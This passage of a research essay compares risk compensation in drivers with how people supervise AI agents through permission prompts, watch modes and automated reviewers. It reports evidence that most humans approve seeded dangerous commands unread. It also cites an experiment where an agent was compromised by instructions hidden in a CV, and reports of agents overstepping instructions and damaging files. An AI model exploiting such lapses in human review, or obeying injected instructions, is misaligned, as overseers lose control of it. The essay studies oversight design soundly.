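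*Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?* (Sorrentino, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent systematic review of ten studies. Most vaccinated people kept up their precautions, although they became less strict over time about keeping their distance and washing their hands. The researchers suggest risk compensation as a possible reason. But risk compensation depends on people feeling safer, and vaccinated and unvaccinated people rated their risk almost identically, at 70.3 and 70.8 out of 100. Vaccinated people may instead have grown tired of the precautions.

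The evidence on driver assistance is more mixed. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) summarises several studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. In two of them, drivers who used it paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. Another found no significant change in speed or following distance. Drivers may therefore give back some of the safety gain by paying less attention, even when they don't drive any faster, and a study that measured only speed would miss this. The finding is relevant to supervising AI agents because that job consists mostly of paying attention.

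### Hedlund's four conditions

If offsets vary this much, estimating their size in advance would help. Hedlund's four conditions for compensation, proposed in a 2000 lecture, are meant to do this. Vrolix gives a rule for each condition, but the rules only describe when people are unlikely to compensate. For example, drivers are unlikely to compensate for a measure they don't notice. The conditions are therefore better for identifying safeguards that people won't offset than for predicting how much they will offset the others.

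The table shows how the conditions apply to a permission prompt, Operator's watch mode and a safeguard that the user never sees. The last is a hypothetical filter on the vendor's servers that removes malicious instructions from web pages before the agent reads them.

| Condition | Permission prompt | Watch mode | Unseen filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, often many times a day | Yes, when the agent pauses | No |
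| Felt effect | The user feels in charge of each action | Mainly inconvenience, and perhaps a sense of danger | None |
| Motive | Strong, because other work is waiting | Strong, for the same reason | Strong, but the user has no reason to think anything has changed |
| Control | The user chooses the task, the access and how carefully to read | The user must stay on the page, but can look elsewhere | The user chooses the task and the access |

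**Visibility.** Evans knew of no case in which road users measurably changed their behaviour in response to a safety measure they couldn't see. Beams inside car doors are an example of such a measure, since most drivers don't know whether they have them. However, one experiment suggests that people can respond to a measure without recognising it as protection. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks on a laboratory test, although they thought of it only as a mount for the tracker and it could not have protected them from anything in the test. But they could still feel the helmet, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how people would respond to a filter on a distant server.

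A better reason to doubt that the filter would escape compensation is that users may notice its results. Serious crashes are so rare that a driver can't tell from experience whether their car has become safer. Agents make mistakes far more often, so a regular user would probably notice if most of those mistakes stopped. They might then trust the agent with more, without learning that the filter exists. Vendors also like to advertise their safeguards, and advertising this one would make users aware of it.

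**Effect.** Hedlund includes here how a measure changes the task and people's attitudes, and whether it makes them feel safer. A permission prompt plausibly makes users feel safer, because they get to decide. Watch mode may have made them feel less safe, since it interrupted them to tell them that a site handled sensitive data. It could still have encouraged risk elsewhere, if users concluded that any site where Operator didn't ask for supervision was safe.

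**Motive.** All three users want to get on with other things, but some may have less caution to give up than others. Vrolix cites the researcher Rune Elvik, who expects people to compensate more when they were already guarding against the danger. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when it is widened. A developer who has kept an agent away from the customer database might allow access once the agent has to ask first, while a developer who connected it to everything on the first day has less caution to give up.

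**Control.** Watch mode gave users less freedom than prompts do, because leaving the page stopped the work, though they could still look at their phones. Users who answer prompts can leave whenever they like, and can also respond by giving the agent riskier tasks or wider access. The filter doesn't restrict users at all, but they use that freedom to compensate only if they feel safer.

The theory therefore predicts that users will offset the largest share of the safety benefit from permission prompts, a smaller share from watch mode, and the smallest from the unseen filter. Because the ranking covers only the share lost, a prompt that prevents a great deal of harm could still be more useful than a filter that prevents a little. The prediction comes from research on drivers, not from studies of people who supervise AI agents.

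## The view that checks fail through habit, not through risk-taking

Peltzman, Wilde and their critics disagree about how much extra risk people take when they feel safer. But many researchers who study automation and computer security, along with some of the companies that make agents, think permission prompts fail because people see so many, nearly all of them harmless, that they stop reading them. A developer who approves the fiftieth command unread may want as much safety as they did at the first, and may not have given the agent any riskier work.

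If checks fail through habit rather than risk-taking, research on speeding and following distances is mostly irrelevant to permission prompts. Evidence from control rooms and from studies of computer warnings is more useful.

### Watching a machine that works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the original argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. They then leave the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and operators gradually lose the skill it requires because they seldom run the plant.

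Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. If people who badly want to notice a fault still miss it, a greater appetite for risk can't be the reason.

Operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make them log the readings, as an attention check. Bainbridge noted that this failed because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who does this may believe they are watching, so they aren't gaming the check.

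Vigilance declines when almost nothing happens, as it might for someone keeping a watch-mode page open, while habituation comes from seeing the same thing repeatedly. Permission prompts mainly cause habituation, since each one interrupts the user and requires a click. But dangerous commands are so rare among them that vigilance can decline too.

### How quickly people stop looking

*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on warnings, describes a study that timed how long people looked at a repeated message. The time fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

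Dismissing a familiar message quickly isn't necessarily a failure, because someone who has read it twice can recognise it in two seconds and has no reason to read it again. But a permission prompt looks the same even when the command inside it changes. According to *When information security depends on font size*, a study of how noticeable warnings are, people can be habituated even to a warning they have never seen if it looks like notifications they already know. A developer may therefore spend only two seconds on a new and dangerous command, as they would on a familiar one.

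Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, looked for habituation in the brain. They put 22 people in a scanner and showed them 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software, six times each in random order. Another 20 screenshots appeared only once, to check that any decline came from repetition and not general tiredness. In most of the regions affected by repetition, including those that process vision, the response fell steadily from the first showing to the sixth. A few regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but the response to warnings fell at a similar rate. Activity rose in two regions of a network associated with mind wandering.

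The participants only had to press a key to show whether an image was common in their experience, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have obeyed the warnings. It is still relevant to the dispute with Peltzman, because their responses weakened even though ignoring a warning saved them no time and didn't help them get any work done. Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation include a motive to change one's behaviour, but habituation seems to happen without one.

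### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about permission prompts comes from a seeded test that Anthropic published in August 2026. A seeded test places a harmless but dangerous-looking item among real ones to measure whether a reviewer catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

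Anthropic put the same commands to its automated reviewer. The table combines the published counts with those that follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers would have added very little even as a second check, since requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

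Testers also got worse as their sessions went on, as expected if they were habituating to the prompts. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

However, most of the failure was there from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the overall share who didn't approve would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so habit formed during the session accounts for only a small part of the misses. Testers may plausibly have brought the habit with them from years of clicking through similar boxes, but the experiment didn't measure this.

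The decline may be partly due to differences in who was in each group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who saw one after 50 other prompts may have included more fast clickers, who were careless to begin with.

A more serious limitation is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects. Maheshri and Winston's objection to driving simulators therefore applies here too. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The missing stakes probably matter more, so a developer guarding their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, though this experiment doesn't show how much more.

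Anthropic also sells the product that won, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. It expects the change to let agents work longer without interruption. The reviewer is designed to block clearly dangerous commands. On a harder test that Anthropic reported in March 2026, with 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewer missed about one in six. The August comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. The March figures partly address this, since the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff.

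Evidence from real work also supports this view, but it is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users had something to lose, but they also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A risk-compensation theorist could also say that the approval prompts had encouraged people to delegate more dangerous tasks.

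Anthropic claims that typical users don't review commands carefully, not that people are incapable of it. In March, it wrote that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, the best-known figure in this debate. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many of them are clicking by reflex, which may be true but can't be established from the approval rate alone.

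Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful developer refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless ones they didn't want. A careless developer refuses one dangerous request and 29 others, perhaps because the agent interrupted at a bad moment. Both approve 97% of the requests, so the approval rate doesn't show which developer caught the dangerous ones. If fewer than 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%.

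In March 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%, so refusals have since fallen from 7% to 3%. This trend is just as ambiguous, because users may have become more habituated or the models may be making fewer requests worth refusing.

When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of plans, so they have not handed over all judgement to the agent. The contrast with permission prompts suggests that something about those prompts in particular puts people off reading them.

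Comparing plans with prompts doesn't show why people respond to them differently, because plans come less often and describe the work in words instead of a line of code, among other differences. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. So although a 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans, it only weakly suggests that they would spot a dangerous one.

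Reading a plan does not guarantee an independent judgement either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work through a policy question with an AI agent. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half still rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

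### Prompts that a careful reader couldn't judge

People can also approve dangerous commands without being habituated or wanting more risk, because the prompt gives them too little information. Paying attention helps a developer little if the prompt shows only the name of a script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

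A second explanation for the gap between plans and prompts is that users may read only where reading helps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits get more informative displays. Uninformative prompts probably also speed up habituation, since people have little reason to keep reading something they can't interpret.

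Volume has a similar effect. If a developer gets 200 prompts in a day and each takes 30 seconds to understand, reading them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. The problem grows as agents do more of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Even a conscientious person in that position has to skip things.

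### What developers report about themselves

*Let the Agent Do It?* asked software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 people in the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents reported | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
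| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Almost half of the respondents believe they read prompts carefully, whereas Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous command about one time in seven. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two groups were different people doing different work. But people who have stopped reading closely may not notice the change, and the researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful. The respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and may think about permissions more than most developers do.

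The interviews partly support both explanations. One participant worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Both accounts fit the view that repetition wears people down. But three participants said they paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox or another controlled environment, which looks more like a sensible response to protection. One had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, which habit wouldn't explain.

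### Overseers who get worse with practice

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must do their own work while supervising the agent, which requires them to keep track of a plan that changes faster than they can follow. This causes fatigue in the short term. Over months, people who delegate their work also lose the expertise they would need to judge it.

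The distinction between tiredness and lost skill matters in practice because a tired developer might recover after a break, but a developer who no longer understands shell commands will approve a dangerous one even when rested.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. Tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training on their approvals could then produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thinking, and weaken oversight further. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not shown that it happens.

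One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an action in the middle of an agent's longer plan is a heavier mental load than evaluating a page from a search engine. They are right about the load, but their evidence for a lasting decline is weaker, because much of it comes from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Some users do seem to adapt, such as experienced Claude Code users, who interrupt their agents more often than others do.

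Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, makes a similar argument. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares people who approve agents' actions to emergency-room nurses. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but after weeks of false alarms becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects reviewers of agents to go quickly from good to adequate to poor.

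Brandwine calls the process normalization of deviance. People take shortcuts, nothing terrible follows, and the shortcuts become normal. This differs slightly from habituation, in which a nurse no longer hears the alarm properly. A nurse who has normalized the shortcut still hears the alarm but has come to believe it can safely wait, and colleagues who do the same thing will reinforce that belief.

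Amazon still uses human review. After a series of outages linked to AI-assisted changes, it began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer who reviews a finished change sees all of it and makes one decision, whereas a permission prompt shows one step of many. But if agents produce enough changes, senior engineers will face the same stream of mostly harmless requests.

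### Where habit and risk compensation predict different things

Both views predict that people will supervise agents less closely than designers hope. They disagree about what would make the supervision better or worse.

| Change | If habit is the cause | If risk compensation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| More harmless prompts | People read each one less | No direct effect |
| Users feel better protected, with the same prompts | Little change | People read less and delegate riskier work |
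| A mistake would do more harm | Little change, unless users know in advance or the prompt looks different | People read more carefully |

**The number of prompts.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment favours habit, because the testers' protection didn't change during a session. A third possibility is that people reasonably learn that the agent is safe. Someone who starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous could use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from past cases. It would put the chance that the next command is dangerous at 1 in 12 after ten harmless prompts, and at 1 in 52 after fifty. Careful reading becomes less worthwhile as that chance falls, even for someone whose attitude to risk hasn't changed.

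An experiment could separate habit from learning. Habituated responses usually recover after a rest or when the signal looks different, but neither should change a developer's belief that the agent rarely makes dangerous mistakes. If refusals of seeded commands rose again after a break, habit would be the better explanation.

The interviewees who relax inside a sandbox seem to show risk compensation, but they may be right that less can go wrong there. A cleaner test would keep the actual danger and the prompts the same and change only how protected users believe they are. For instance, a company could run an automated reviewer behind everyone's prompts and tell only half the users about it. Risk compensation predicts that the informed half will read less carefully and hand over riskier tasks, while an explanation based entirely on habit predicts no difference between the halves.

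*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) may be relevant. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could write their own rules in advance stopped fewer excessive actions than those who approved actions one at a time or relied on an automated reviewer. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but they had set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had many prompts to answer, and a person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went through.

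The surveys support the economists' view of how people respond to higher stakes. About three quarters of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they check riskier requests more carefully, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, also adjusted their oversight to the stakes they perceived. People who do this are trading time against safety, much as Peltzman's drivers do.

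But a developer can read a deletion request more carefully only after noticing that it is one. Developers who know beforehand that the agent is working on a live database can slow down for the whole session. When the only sign of danger is one word in the fiftieth identical-looking box, they may approve the deletion even though they intend to be careful with such requests. This would reconcile the survey with the experiment, in which most testers approved a command whose danger was plain to anyone who read it.

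The two failures can also occur together, which is worse than either alone. Take the imaginary company whose prompts would prevent 100 harmful actions a year if developers read them. Suppose the developers catch only 14 of the 100, roughly the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but trust the prompts enough to give their agents riskier work, which adds 20 harmful actions. The company would then have six more harmful actions a year than with no prompts. If the developers read every prompt, it would still have far fewer, even with the riskier work.

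## Do people take more risk because a check is there?

No study seems to have directly tested whether people take more risk because a check is there, either in cars or with AI agents. Drivers pay less attention once they are used to partial driving automation, and most of those who have received attention reminders say the reminders make them feel safer. Some users of AI tools also find warnings reassuring. But people can feel safer without taking more risk, and in these studies the check nearly always came with something else that could explain their behavior.

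### Volvo's stronger reminder

Between late 2016 and 2019, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent each of 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that alerted drivers to steer if a sensor in the wheel detected they had let go for too long. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used video to measure how much of their highway time the drivers spent on other things, such as holding a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls.

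Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The second update made the reminder harder to ignore. A picture of two hands on a wheel turned from amber to red, and the tones became more urgent. The table shows the share of driving time that each group spent on distracting tasks.

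| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (stronger reminder) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, their distraction under Pilot Assist had more than tripled. From the start, Group C spent about a third of its time with Pilot Assist on other tasks.

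Group C's drivers had the most insistent reminder and were also the most distracted, but risk compensation is only one possible explanation because the groups differed in other ways. Group C's training had stressed the benefits of the automation, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours, and the updates had changed how Pilot Assist steered. Its drivers were the most distracted even without automation, so they may have been more distractible to begin with.

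The rise in groups A and B is better evidence that drivers relax with experience, but it comes from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist on highways for a combined 36 minutes or so, and the 24.7% of that time they spent distracted was roughly nine minutes. The researchers also suspect that some cautious drivers stopped using the system after trying it, which would leave the more trusting drivers in the later figures.

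The figures on hands-free driving also need care, because the large relative increase started from a low base. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), an earlier report on group A that IIHS later corrected, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist. In the 2024 analysis, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

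### Separating the reminder from the automation

A Volvo driver who picked up a phone while Pilot Assist was on may have trusted the steering or expected the reminder to bring their attention back in time. Testing which explanation is right would require a comparison group with the automation but no reminder, which would be hard to justify on public roads.

The same problem affects a survey of about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation, described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Cadillac and Tesla locked out drivers who ignored reminders and Nissan did not, so owners whose cars had stricter checks were more comfortable treating them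 as self-driving.

Risk compensation would produce this pattern, but so could more ordinary causes. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. A carmaker that encourages drivers to do less also has more reason to add a lockout.

The owners' opinions of the reminders are more relevant. The vast majority of those who had received one said it was helpful and made them feel safer using the automation. Most owners, once told the purpose of lockouts, thought those would make them feel safer too. So reminders can produce the sense of protection that Hedlund's conditions for compensation require. IIHS interprets the same answers as a sign that drivers would accept these checks more widely. Both interpretations could be right, because the answers don't show whether anyone looked away for longer expecting a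 reminder.

Crash records should show whether drivers offset the safety gains from automation by taking more risk. IIHS (2024) compared police-reported crashes in 17 states for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, the rate of front-to-rear crashes was 54% lower for those with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those that also had partial automation. However, the apparent benefit of partial automation was the same on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on. Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains some of the difference.

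Partial automation therefore added no clear benefit. In the formula *D*(1 − *c*), a net benefit of zero could mean that the automation prevents no crashes (*D* = 0) or that distraction causes as many as the automation prevents (*c* = 1). Peltzman's flat death rate was ambiguous in the same way. Drivers may also use the automation too seldom for an effect to appear. The Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for about 23% of their highway time, so a system that halved crashes while on would reduce highway crashes by only about 11%. The crash records also don't show whether the system was on.

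### Warnings that reassure

In the most relevant experiment on AI agents, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026, *Are You Sure?*) randomly assigned 303 people to one of three kinds of warning. Participants did realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate, on a platform called HAT-Lab. The researchers had secretly compromised the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a CV, so that it misled its user.

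| Warning | Attacks that participants noticed |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every answer | 20% |
| An alert about a suspicious answer, which stopped work until the user acknowledged it | 25% |

Participants who missed the attacks often trusted agents more afterward, especially if they had seen the reminders or the alerts. One participant was warned about an agent that was deceiving them, and said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

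The experiment doesn't establish that the warnings caused the extra trust. Every participant got a warning of some kind, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have grown without one after three tasks with an apparently helpful agent. Looking only at people who missed the attacks adds a bias, because the stronger warnings probably alerted the more sceptical participants, which would leave an unusually trusting group among those who noticed nothing. Li and colleagues also give the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, which makes any comparison between the groups less reliable.

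Even if the warnings raised trust, they seem to have helped on balance, since participants with the alert noticed about three times as many attacks as those with only the opening notice. The gain was largest where the agent's work was easy to check. The share of attacks noticed rose from 9.8% to 50% with an agent that searched the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% with one that handled email.

The researchers chose the tasks and what the agent could access, so participants couldn't respond to the check by giving the agent more dangerous tasks. In real work, that is probably the most harmful form of risk compensation.

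*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, September 2026) reports a field study in which 45 frequent chatbot users chose their own tasks. They used a browser extension in which a second model reviewed each answer and flagged problems such as invented facts. The extension hid its flags for the first week and showed them for the second. It could have made users feel protected in the way an attention check might, but it wasn't one, because they could ignore the flags and carry on.

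The flags changed how users treated particular answers more than they changed users' opinions of chatbots in general. Users' average rating of chatbots' correctness fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, while overall trust barely changed, from 3.27 to 3.20. When the researchers asked a few weeks later about chatbot use without the extension, 27 of the 45 described more caution, more scrutiny or less trust.

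Some results suggest risk compensation. While the flags were visible, users reported doing less of all five kinds of checking the researchers asked about, including verifying important information elsewhere. Only the decline in seeking alternative viewpoints, from 3.64 to 2.93 out of 5, was statistically significant. One user felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That comfort was only partly justified, because the reviewing model correctly judged whether there was a problem in 75% of the 100 conversations it was tested on.

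But the study had no control group, and its two surveys asked about different periods. The researchers also paid users up to $40 extra for rating flags, and this rating may have replaced some of their usual checking. The chat logs, which don't depend on memory, show no clear change. Users challenged an answer or asked for evidence after 10.8% of visible flags and 8.7% of hidden ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

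### Approving less, interrupting more

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) covers Anthropic's research on how Claude Code users' approvals and interruptions change with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act entirely without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns to 9%.

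Users gained the extra freedom in the first change by switching the prompts off, so it is not risk compensation in response to prompts. If anything, risk compensation theory predicts the second change. Henderson slowed down while a child in the car was unbuckled, and a developer who turns off permission prompts might similarly watch the agent more closely.

Users who have turned prompts off may also interrupt more because they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a prompt. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it did, and sessions were all about the same length, users would have to be interrupting in about 1% of turns with prompts and 21% without, and such a large gap seems unlikely. Experienced users may also have learned to recognise when an agent is going wrong.

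Anthropic cautions that some users may have switched to automatic approval without becoming more willing to accept risk. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, and these users may have been adjusting it to their preferences as they got to know it. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who had bad experiences may have left earlier.

### When the maker relaxes the check

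Companies can also trade safety for convenience. In December 2025, Tesla relaxed its warnings about phone use in cars running Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced partial automation system. In *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that when someone asked whether drivers could now text, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The road test in Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive* (2025) matched Musk's answer. Using a phone in light traffic set off no alerts, but in heavy congestion the car alerted the driver to watch the road.

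If FSD had become safer, Tesla was acting much like Peltzman's drivers, who give up part of a safety gain for the freedom to do something else. Musk had said Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics before allowing texting. But those statistics came from drivers whom the car was still warning to watch the road. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at IIHS, told Rogelberg that existing safety assessments no longer apply once the driver's role changes.

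The same mistake is possible with AI agents. Suppose a company finds that agents rarely cause damage when users approve each command. It can't conclude that the agents would be safe without approval unless it also knows how many dangerous commands the users refused.

Tesla also had less to lose than a driver who makes the same trade. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) points out that the company accepted no liability when it made the change, and texting at the wheel remained illegal in nearly every US state. Tesla does face some risk, since earlier in 2025 a Miami jury had ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash. But most of the physical danger falls on its customers and the people around them, as it fell on pedestrians in Peltzman's account.

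NBC News has since found 43 videos that appear to show Tesla drivers asleep or distracted at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, September 2026). One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." The owner's reason was the quality of the driving, and he or she didn't mention the warnings. The videos are too few and too haphazard a sample to show whether sleeping at the wheel has become more common since Tesla relaxed the warnings.

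The videos prompted Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi to call for the federal road-safety agency to make sure carmakers guard against foreseeable misuse (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). In November, Tesla began releasing another version of FSD, which still requires an attentive driver (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). The agency is also investigating cars that ran red lights with FSD on, including whether their drivers had enough warning or time to step in.

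### The missing experiment

A check is easier to separate from the automation with an AI agent than with a car, because a company can switch off permission prompts and still limit the damage. The company could randomly assign developers to three groups, all using the same agent for their real work.

| Group | Permission prompts | What the company tells developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | The agent acts without asking |
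| 2 | Yes | Most people approve dangerous commands, as 86% of testers did in Anthropic's experiment |
| 3 | Yes | A user who reads the prompts carefully can stop a dangerous command before it runs |

The messages to groups 2 and 3 are both true, but one makes the check sound weak and the other makes the same check sound strong. An automated reviewer could back up all three groups to prevent serious harm. The company would have to tell all the developers about it in the same words, and knowing about it might make them all bolder and shrink the differences between groups.

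The company would then compare which tasks developers give the agent, how much access they allow it, and how long they leave it alone. It would also use seeded tests to measure how well groups 2 and 3 read their prompts. Choices on the first day are especially informative because developers make them before they have had time to get used to the study's prompts.

Comparing groups 2 and 3 gives the clearest test of risk compensation. Developers in both get the same interruptions, so if group 3 delegates riskier work, the likely reason is that its members feel better protected. Comparing either group with group 1 is harder to interpret, because developers may delegate less to an agent that keeps interrupting them, which could hide compensation. That comparison is still needed to find out whether prompts reduce harm overall.

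| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Group 3 delegates riskier work than group 2 and in time suffers about as much harm as group 1 | People return to the risk they are willing to accept, as Wilde argued |
| Group 3 delegates riskier work than group 2 but suffers clearly less harm than group 1 | People give back only part of the safety gain |
| Groups 2 and 3 delegate similar work, and both catch fewer seeded commands as prompts accumulate | Checks fail through habit |
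| All three groups delegate riskier work over the months, by similar amounts | People come to trust the agent, whatever the check |

Peltzman's model is compatible with either of the first two results. To estimate the offset, the company could ask reviewers who don't know which group each developer is in how much harm the delegated work would do without supervision. Suppose they expect 100 harmful actions from group 1's work and 130 from group 3's, and the prompts stop half. If group 3 had delegated the same work as group 1, the prompts would have prevented 50 harmful actions and left 50. With the riskier work, 65 remain. The extra 15 cancel part of the reduction of 50, so the offset is 15/50, or 0.3.

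The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 20% of group 2 and 30% of group 3 connected the agent to live data, the company would need about 290 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it would need almost 1,100 in each. A study the size of Volvo's or *Safety Nudges* could easily miss an effect large enough to matter.

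Many companies would be reluctant to let a third of their developers work without prompts. They could still run groups 2 and 3, which differ only in a sentence on the setup screen.

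## How people get round attention checks

A driver can defeat an attention check by learning what it measures and supplying that, even if the check doesn't make the driver feel safer and the driver still notices it. The best evidence that people learn this comes from 14 drivers who had a Tesla for a month and had never used partial automation before. By the fourth week, they were triggering more attention reminders than in the first week, but they let far fewer of them go past the initial stage.

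Some people deliberately get round attention checks with weights and gadgets. Users of AI agents seldom need these, because the agent's maker usually provides a setting that turns the check off.

### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 reminders

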